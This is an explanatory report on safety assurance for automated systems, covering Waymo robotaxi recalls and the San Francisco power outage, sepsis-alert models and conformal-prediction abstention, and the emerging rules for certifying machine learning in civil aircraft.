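On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that, according to the regulator, most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's had recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, a car moved off while a student was crossing the street. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

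Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between mid-November 2025 and March 2026. The lack of citations is also more than luck. Waymo's cars received 12 in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, and at that rate they would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November.

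However, a car can be cited only if someone sees or records the violation. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. A clean record since March is therefore good evidence about Austin but much weaker evidence about cities without cameras. It also doesn't explain what went wrong over the winter, which NHTSA is now investigating. The wrong answer in January shows that the original defect need not be the cause.

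### Flooded roads and ISO 21448

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. The water was too deep, and a car in such water can lose control.

The sensors detected the water and the brakes worked, but the software, though it ran as designed, responded too weakly. The car industry's standard for such hazards is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise even though every component does what its designers built it to do. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a short circuit that disables a brake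 controller.

The standard traces such a hazard to a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is an omission in the specification, or sensors and software that are not capable enough. A triggering condition is a circumstance that makes the insufficiency dangerous. In the flood case, the insufficiency was that the car slowed but did not stop, and the triggering condition was deep water on a faster road. In shallow puddles, slowing would have been harmless and arguably better than stopping, since a car that stops abruptly on a fast road may be hit from behind.

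Waymo issued another recall in November 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall came after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software has to keep following an instruction while the person who gave it is out of view. Waymo had completed an update by 6 November.

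ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with the known hazardous situations by improving the design or by keeping the car away from them. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving, and must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard is useful because it requires developers to look for hazards in a system that works as specified, which an analysis of component failures would miss. But developers cannot use it to determine how many unknown situations remain. Waymo had already restricted driving in some flood conditions before April, since its filing refers to "additional" restrictions, but it still missed this situation.

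In some situations, even the right behaviour is hard to specify. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution given the children nearby at drop-off time. It will examine both speed limits and how the software is supposed to behave near schools. Appropriate caution is harder to specify than a speed limit because it first has to be turned into numbers.

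### Freeway construction zones

The next recall concerned construction zones, where temporary signs and cones override the permanent markings. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

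Waymo gives two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus defect, because in both cases the software put the less important of two sensible goals first. Engineers can correct the priorities for conflicts they have seen, but the software has too many goals for anyone to list every conflict that might arise on a road.

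Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. The update helped cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance in such cases. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. At about the same time, a Waymo car on another freeway tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

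California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had come after restrictions and corrective action in May, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The California order will stay in force until the company shows that its fix is effective.

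The June software may have reduced the rate of incursions even though they happened again. The filings do not give the number of freeway miles or construction zones the cars met before and after the update, so they do not rule this out. Waymo describes the new problem as one of unusual circumstances. But even if incursions are rare on average, each one endangers construction workers, because a car that enters their lane at speed leaves them little time to react. The California regulator was right to act without waiting for a collision.

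### Narrowing the operational design domain

Waymo responded fastest to these failures by restricting where its cars could drive. On the day of the flood, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude more places and weather conditions. It also stopped or limited freeway driving before it knew the causes of the failures there. A software fix for the school bus failures, by contrast, reached the last car 56 days after the first known event.

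Narrowing the operational design domain prevents failures in the excluded conditions even if no one understands the defect, which makes it more certain than most other remedies. A car that is kept off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone, whatever is wrong with its software.

How certain a restriction is to work depends on how easily the company can recognise the excluded conditions beforehand. Freeways are easy to identify because they are on the map. Floods are harder because the company has to rely on forecasts and know which roads collect water, so the restriction lowers the risk without eliminating it. Restrictions also have drawbacks. A car barred from freeways has to make the same trip on surface streets, which takes longer and exposes it to pedestrians and intersections.

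School buses fall in between. They can stop on almost any street, but they run on known routes at known times. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children arrive and leave until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo declined. Koopman lists other measures the company could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding buses by using the apps that show parents where a bus is. He also suggests that states give robotaxi fleets penalty points, as they do human drivers, and suspend fleets or bar them from driving in certain conditions when they accumulate too many.

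One of Koopman's readers objected that a fleet that prevents many deaths and injuries should be allowed some rare mistakes. This is a good argument against taking robotaxis off the road altogether, but a weaker one against restricting them for a few hours a day, because the fleet keeps most of its benefit while engineers work on the defect. A points system would have to account for the fleet's size, since several thousand cars will collect more points than one driver even if each drives better. But the cars run the same software, so one car's mistake is likely to recur in the others until Waymo changes the code.

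### The San Francisco power cut

Cars that share software and support staff can also fail at the same time. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

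Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

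This kind of fallback can fail abruptly, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer. The assistants can then handle 80 requests a minute.

- **On a normal day,** each car drives for 20 minutes between requests. The fleet sends about 39 requests a minute, the assistants have time to spare, and about 2% of the cars are waiting at any moment.
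- **In a power cut,** each car drives for only 5 minutes between requests. Even with instant attention from an assistant, the fleet would send about 145 requests a minute, far more than 80. Each car now gets one answer every 10 minutes. It drives for 5 of those minutes and stands still for the other 5, so on average 400 cars are stationary.

Requests per car are four times as frequent, but the number of stationary cars has risen about twentyfold. Each stationary car also delays the cars behind it, some of which are robotaxis. Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

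The underlying mistake, which aircraft engineers would recognise, is to assume that cars will need help independently of one another. A small team can support a large fleet when requests rarely coincide, but a power cut can leave many cars needing help at once. Stopping is normally a robotaxi's safe state, but it is no longer safe when hundreds of cars do it, because they can hold up an ambulance.

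Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also announced an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests for remote assistance, which helps more than hiring if demand can quadruple within minutes. But it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. That may be a smaller loss than it seems, given the wrong answer in Austin, but it makes the software's own decisions at dark intersections more important. The freeway remedy of June 2026 instead made more use of remote assistance, which could run short again if many cars meet closures at the same time.

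The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. This is reasonable in San Francisco, where an earthquake could cut the cars off from their remote assistants altogether. Each car would then have to find a place to pull over by itself, on streets that debris or other robotaxis might already be blocking.

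## Sepsis alarms that can decline to answer

A Waymo car that has low confidence about a dark intersection can stop and request help, but hospital prediction tools often have no equivalent. They produce a number for every patient, including patients unlike any in their training data. This has been a problem for alarms that warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Some newer alarms can abstain, or decline to give an answer.

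### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is easier to treat early, but its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. More than half of US hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score between 0 and 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. The first version used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk.

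Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

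The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already begun treating most of the septic patients it found; only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic's figures were higher partly because its developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting signs in the records that doctors already suspect sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 patients. The model looked accurate when the evaluation included predictions made after patients had received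 tests or treatment for sepsis, even though those predictions came too late to help.

### Why nobody noticed

The screen showed a new score every 15 minutes in the same format, whether or not the model had any basis for it, and never marked one as unreliable. Staff notice false alarms, but a missed case looks the same as a healthy patient. A hospital can count its missed cases only by comparing old scores with later diagnoses, as the Michigan team did.

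The start of the COVID-19 pandemic caused a failure in sepsis alerts that hospital staff noticed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. If the change in patients had lowered scores instead, there would have been fewer alerts and nobody would have had a reason to complain.

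The model's performance also varied by hospital. AUCs in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A cancer ward might therefore have been relying on scores much less accurate than Epic had advertised, with no sign of this on the screen.

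### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees and was trained on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. However, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

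Most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a score of 30 would set off an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases without knowing it.

The evaluation also left out two important groups of septic patients. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of septic cases, depending on the site. The researchers also could not count septic patients whom doctors never tested and treated for infection.

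Epic's advice about the first hour is a crude form of abstention. Somebody noticed that the score is unreliable in that situation and wrote a rule for it. Such rules cover only situations people have already noticed, so researchers have looked for more general methods.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. It needs no assumptions about the model and few about the data, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For a 90% guarantee, the procedure can be as simple as this:

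1. Set aside 99 patients whose outcomes are known and whose records played no part in training.
2. Score each one for how unusual the true outcome looks to the model. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that outcome.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score of each possible answer and keep every answer that does not exceed the threshold.

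Suppose the new patient comes from the same distribution as the other 99. The score of the new patient's true outcome is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The procedure keeps the true outcome if its score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this figure. In general, with *n* patients and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

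*r* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The argument does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model gets a high threshold, so it withholds more answers.

If the threshold is 0.7, for example, and the model gives a patient a 20% chance of sepsis, the system keeps "no sepsis", which scores 0.2, and drops "sepsis", which scores 0.8. If the model gives a 50% chance, both answers score 0.5 and the system keeps both, which it can report as "don't know". With a low threshold, it can also keep neither. A hospital has to decide in advance what staff should do when the system keeps both answers or neither.

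The 90% applies to all patients together, and the error rate can be higher among those who get a single answer. A set that contains both answers is always right, so if 40 patients in 100 get both, the ten expected errors all fall on the other 60, an error rate of about 17%. With a small calibration sample, the threshold also depends partly on chance. With 99 calibration patients, the true coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) will typically lie between 87% and 93%.

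### When the guarantee breaks

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the 100 patients were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Patients at one hospital over a short period roughly meet this condition, but including a patient from another hospital may violate it, because hospitals differ in whom they treat and which tests they order. If so, the new patient's score is not equally likely to take each place in the ranking, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

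*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of chronic kidney disease on data from a different hospital, where coverage fell from 97% to as little as 22% against a target of 90%. Two of the models gave nearly every patient a single answer, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Calculating coverage requires the true diagnoses, which a hospital often learns only later. Until then, operators get no warning of this failure, as with the Epic model, although the paper argues that a fall in coverage alerts them to distribution shift immediately.

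A change in how common each disease is can also break the guarantee, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed with tissue images. The paper recommends recalibrating with cases from each new site, which is sound advice for a hospital with enough confirmed diagnoses. Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that this restored coverage in a COVID-19 case study but made the prediction sets much less informative.

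Even without any shift, the guarantee holds on average over all patients, not for each group of them. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes predicting deaths in intensive care from the records of 106,488 patients in 82 US hospitals. With one model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of the patients died, so a method can get close to 90% by predicting survival for nearly everyone.

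Setting separate thresholds by predicted risk and outcome raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%. It also returned both answers, "survives" and "dies", for 63.7% of all patients, which reflects the uncertainty but leaves doctors without help in most cases. Hospitals can protect a few chosen groups in this way, but not every kind of patient, because mathematicians have proved that coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual case without further assumptions. A study by You and colleagues also shows that figures pooled across hospitals can mislead, because too much coverage at one site offsets too little at another.

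### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, uses conformal prediction to check whether it should score a patient at all. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe three stages:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's measurements and their timing into a shorter list of numbers, designed to depend less on which tests a hospital happens to run.
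2. A conformal test compares this list with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the match is too poor, the system returns "indeterminate" and stops.
3. Otherwise, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis in the next 4 to 48 hours.

The test screens the patient's data before COMPOSER makes a prediction, whereas the textbook procedure screens the possible answers. COMPOSER therefore abstains when the patient's data is unfamiliar or much of it is missing. Passing the test does not guarantee that the risk score is right.

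The researchers trained and tested the system on 515,720 patients from two medical centres. It returned "indeterminate" for roughly 20% of prediction windows from patients without sepsis and 8% from patients with it. In the second centre's intensive care unit, it produced 85.5% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network, which in a 20-bed unit would mean a fall from about six an hour to one. Some of that improvement may come from the system's first stage rather than its ability to decline, since the ordinary network had neither. About three in four of the system's alarms were still false.

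Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear what a nurse should do with an indeterminate result. If a 20-bed unit scores its patients hourly and a fifth of the results are indeterminate, there will be 96 indeterminate results a day, too many to send each one to a doctor. If the system does not report them, staff cannot distinguish these patients from low-risk ones. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data might prompt an order for more laboratory tests. They also propose tracking the weekly rate of indeterminate results as a sign that the model needs adjusting. This rate is a better warning than a fall in coverage because it can be measured without knowing the diagnoses.

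### The San Diego deployment

In December 2022 the university's two emergency departments began sending COMPOSER's alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 septic patients from the next 145 days with 5,065 from the 705 days before. Nurses received fewer than two alerts each per month, and in over half of cases they replied that they would notify a doctor immediately. With the alerts, 53.4% of patients received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments, compared with the 48.4% that a statistical model predicted without them.

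In-hospital mortality was 9.5%, while the statistical model predicted 11.4% without the deployment, a difference of 22 lives in five months. However, mortality before the deployment had averaged 10.3%. Compared with that average, the reduction is only 0.8 percentage points, or about nine lives. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The prediction may well be right, because it adjusts for season and for how ill the patients were, but nobody could observe what mortality would have been without the deployment.

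A before-and-after study can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Both departments switched to COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group, and the earlier period included much of the pandemic. The alerts may also have changed which patients counted as septic, since the Sepsis-3 definition relies on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before deployment and 7.9 after. If the additional patients were mild cases that doctors would not have tested before, the mortality rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one. The two groups were about equally ill at diagnosis, which is evidence against this explanation. The increase could also be seasonal, since the second period was mostly winter, when infections are more common.

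Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It also does not show how much abstention contributed, because no department used COMPOSER without abstention. The result is promising enough to justify a trial that assigns patients or wards to the alerts at random, which would address most of these doubts.

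### Language models that should abstain

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a language model that the San Diego group has since added to COMPOSER. When the risk score falls in a range where it is not very informative, the language model weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure. This gives the system an option besides sounding an alarm or staying silent in uncertain cases. But the language model must also detect when it lacks the information to decide.

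Evidence from psychiatry suggests that many language models are bad at judging when to decline to answer. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave models case descriptions that experts had judged either sufficient or insufficient for a diagnosis, and told them they could abstain. Most models diagnosed more than 60% of the insufficient cases, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B did so less often, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. Both are fairly small models from early 2025, so the strongest current models may do better.

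Giving a model the option to abstain may change its general willingness to answer more than its ability to recognise missing information. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that allowing abstention on multiple-choice medical questions affected models' uncertainty much more than removing key details from the questions did. A well-designed system should respond strongly to the missing details. The paper found conformal prediction generally useful for identifying overconfident answers, but the method needs calibration questions that resemble the ones the system receives in use.

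Several models can make the same mistake, so waiting for them to agree is not a safe substitute for abstaining. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes using the course of the models' discussion over several rounds, not just their final vote, to decide when to abstain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) divides abstention into asking for more information about the patient and passing the case to a clinician. The distinction is useful because a missing test result and a truly ambiguous case need different responses.

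### The cost of abstaining

When an alarm abstains, the clinician has to decide without its help. Researchers usually assume that clinicians will decide as well as they would have if there had been no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment.

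The clinicians first worked alone. Then one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter, and showed a message that the model "defers to you". The table gives the results for the predictions that the filter selected.

| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
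|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments, which may be more dangerous in respiratory failure. The researchers built the filter from the known diagnoses, so it was far better than any real one.

Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among those who had used clinical decision tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The study was an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. It also tested only a message saying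 that the system was deferring, with no further detail. A message that named the missing information, such as a blood count, would give the clinician a next step and might be harder to mistake for a negative result.

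## Certifying machine learning for civil aircraft

In civil aviation, software that could affect safety has to satisfy a regulator before it flies, whereas hospitals installed Epic's sepsis alarm years before they learned how well it worked. Regulators and manufacturers have a method that works for conventional software, but they are still writing one for machine learning. The drafts exclude models that keep learning in flight and systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

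### How regulators approve airborne software

The main guidance is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It sets no failure rate for software. Instead, it demands more thorough work the more harm a failure could do. In outline, engineers:

1. Assess what would happen if the software failed and assign a design assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety.
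2. Write requirements, such as "sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up".
3. Break these into details that a programmer can turn into code, and record which lines of code implement which requirement. This is traceability.
4. Test the program against the requirements, for instance at 499 and 501 feet.
5. Measure which code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may need another test, or it may do something nobody asked for.

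At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning has two conditions, so three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (no warning) and low with the gear down (no warning).

Verifying aircraft software against its requirements is slow and mostly simple work, and it has an excellent record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in this verification. They trace the failures that did occur to the requirements. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

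### Where training breaks the chain

The first step still works for a neural network, because the harm from a failure does not depend on how engineers built the software. The later steps are harder, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe the problems in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Engineers can require a camera system to detect an aircraft three kilometres away, but they cannot break this down into a requirement for each of a network's weights, so they cannot trace a weight back to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercised also gives them almost no information about how the network will handle a new image. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single test image can achieve 100% coverage.

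Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer on the aircraft. The conversion can subtly change the network's outputs, so tests of the original may not apply to the converted version.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill these gaps with learning assurance, a set of activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its main requirements, which amount to the following sequence:

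1. Define the model's operational design domain.
2. Show that the training, validation and test data represent that domain, with correct labels and no critical gaps.
3. Document the training so that an auditor can trace any version of the model to the data and settings that produced it.
4. Test the trained model on independent data, check that small changes in the input do not upset it, and put a bound on how much worse it may do on new inputs.
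5. Convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
6. Monitor the model in service. If it needs retraining, do this on the ground and treat the result as a controlled change.

Developers must also be able to explain the model's behaviour to auditors, and its outputs to the people who use them. If they cannot fully explain how the model works, EASA expects additional safety measures.

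The bound in step 4 can be quite simple. Suppose a network gets a certain share of *n* independent test images wrong. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin added to the test error rate is 1.2 percentage points. A detector that missed 2% of aircraft in the test therefore misses at most 3.2% of new ones. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. The result holds only if the test images are independent and come from the same distribution as images in service. It therefore does not cover distribution shift, and consecutive frames of one video do not count as independent images.

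To show that the data have no gaps, developers can divide the operational design domain into small boxes and check each one. EASA suggests this approach, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), which identifies the number of dimensions, or conditions, as the main obstacle. If developers divide each condition into ten ranges, three conditions such as visibility, distance and the height of the sun give 1,000 boxes, and ten conditions give ten billion. Developers also have to choose the conditions, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that they have had no further guidance on defining these domains.

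### Levels of automation

EASA also classifies systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) described four levels to Asian and Pacific regulators in September:

- **Level 0:** AI collects or analyses information without any link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** AI assists a person, for example by suggesting a cruising altitude.
- **Level 2:** AI takes decisions or actions itself under human oversight.
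- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A Level 1 system only gives advice, but bad advice at the wrong moment can still be dangerous. EASA therefore bases its requirements on both the system's authority and the harm it could do. It also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. He gives 2050 as the date for systems whose decisions people cannot override.

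### The rules in preparation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. It would turn learning assurance and the related requirements for explanation, human oversight and risk assessment into detailed specifications. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation website, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems that could fail catastrophically. The consultation ran until 10 February 2026.

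This proposal is a general framework, and a second is meant to connect it to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control. According to the drone website, the second proposal was expected in 2026, but EASA's September summary lists only the first. That month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was still moving towards requirements for each field.

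Manufacturers will also need an industry standard on how to comply. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing one since 2019, and it is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Developers assess the constituent as a whole and apply conventional standards to the rest of the system. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to models that are trained on labelled examples, do not change in service and need no more than level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

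The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual projects towards general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. It would keep existing aviation rules where they are adequate, begin with low-risk uses and hold the designer responsible for whatever the system does. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which the designer has finished training, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation, and calls for a separate approach to each. The FAA will approve learned AI first.

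It makes sense to begin with fixed models because evidence collected before approval applies to one particular model, and may no longer apply if that model changes itself in flight. However, a fixed model cannot adapt when its surroundings change, so the operator has to notice the change and wait for an approved update.

Language models have no clear route to approval for critical functions. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places them under "hybrid AI", and according to the drone website, NPA 2025-07 excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact. Language models also learn mostly by predicting text, which seems to put them outside the first edition of ED-324. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June extends to Level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but it is still exploratory.

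### A cruise-altitude adviser and a traffic detector

The Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace was an early test of the FAA's approach. It suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose a function whose failure would have little consequence (level D) so that they could focus on the evidence needed to certify a neural network.

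Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the data and training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, its tool for settling novel certification questions. The approval covers the method of showing compliance, but not the product itself. The method may also be hard to reuse for vision systems, because this network replaces an algorithm that engineers already understand and can compare it with.

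PilotEye, a more ambitious system from the Swiss company Daedalean, uses a camera to find gliders, birds and other hazards that may not appear on a pilot's traffic display. Daedalean is seeking level C approval from EASA and the FAA at the same time. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025, while a sponsored article in AIN (2025) gave the expected date as the end of that year. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the system had passed two of four audits by October 2025, and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation.

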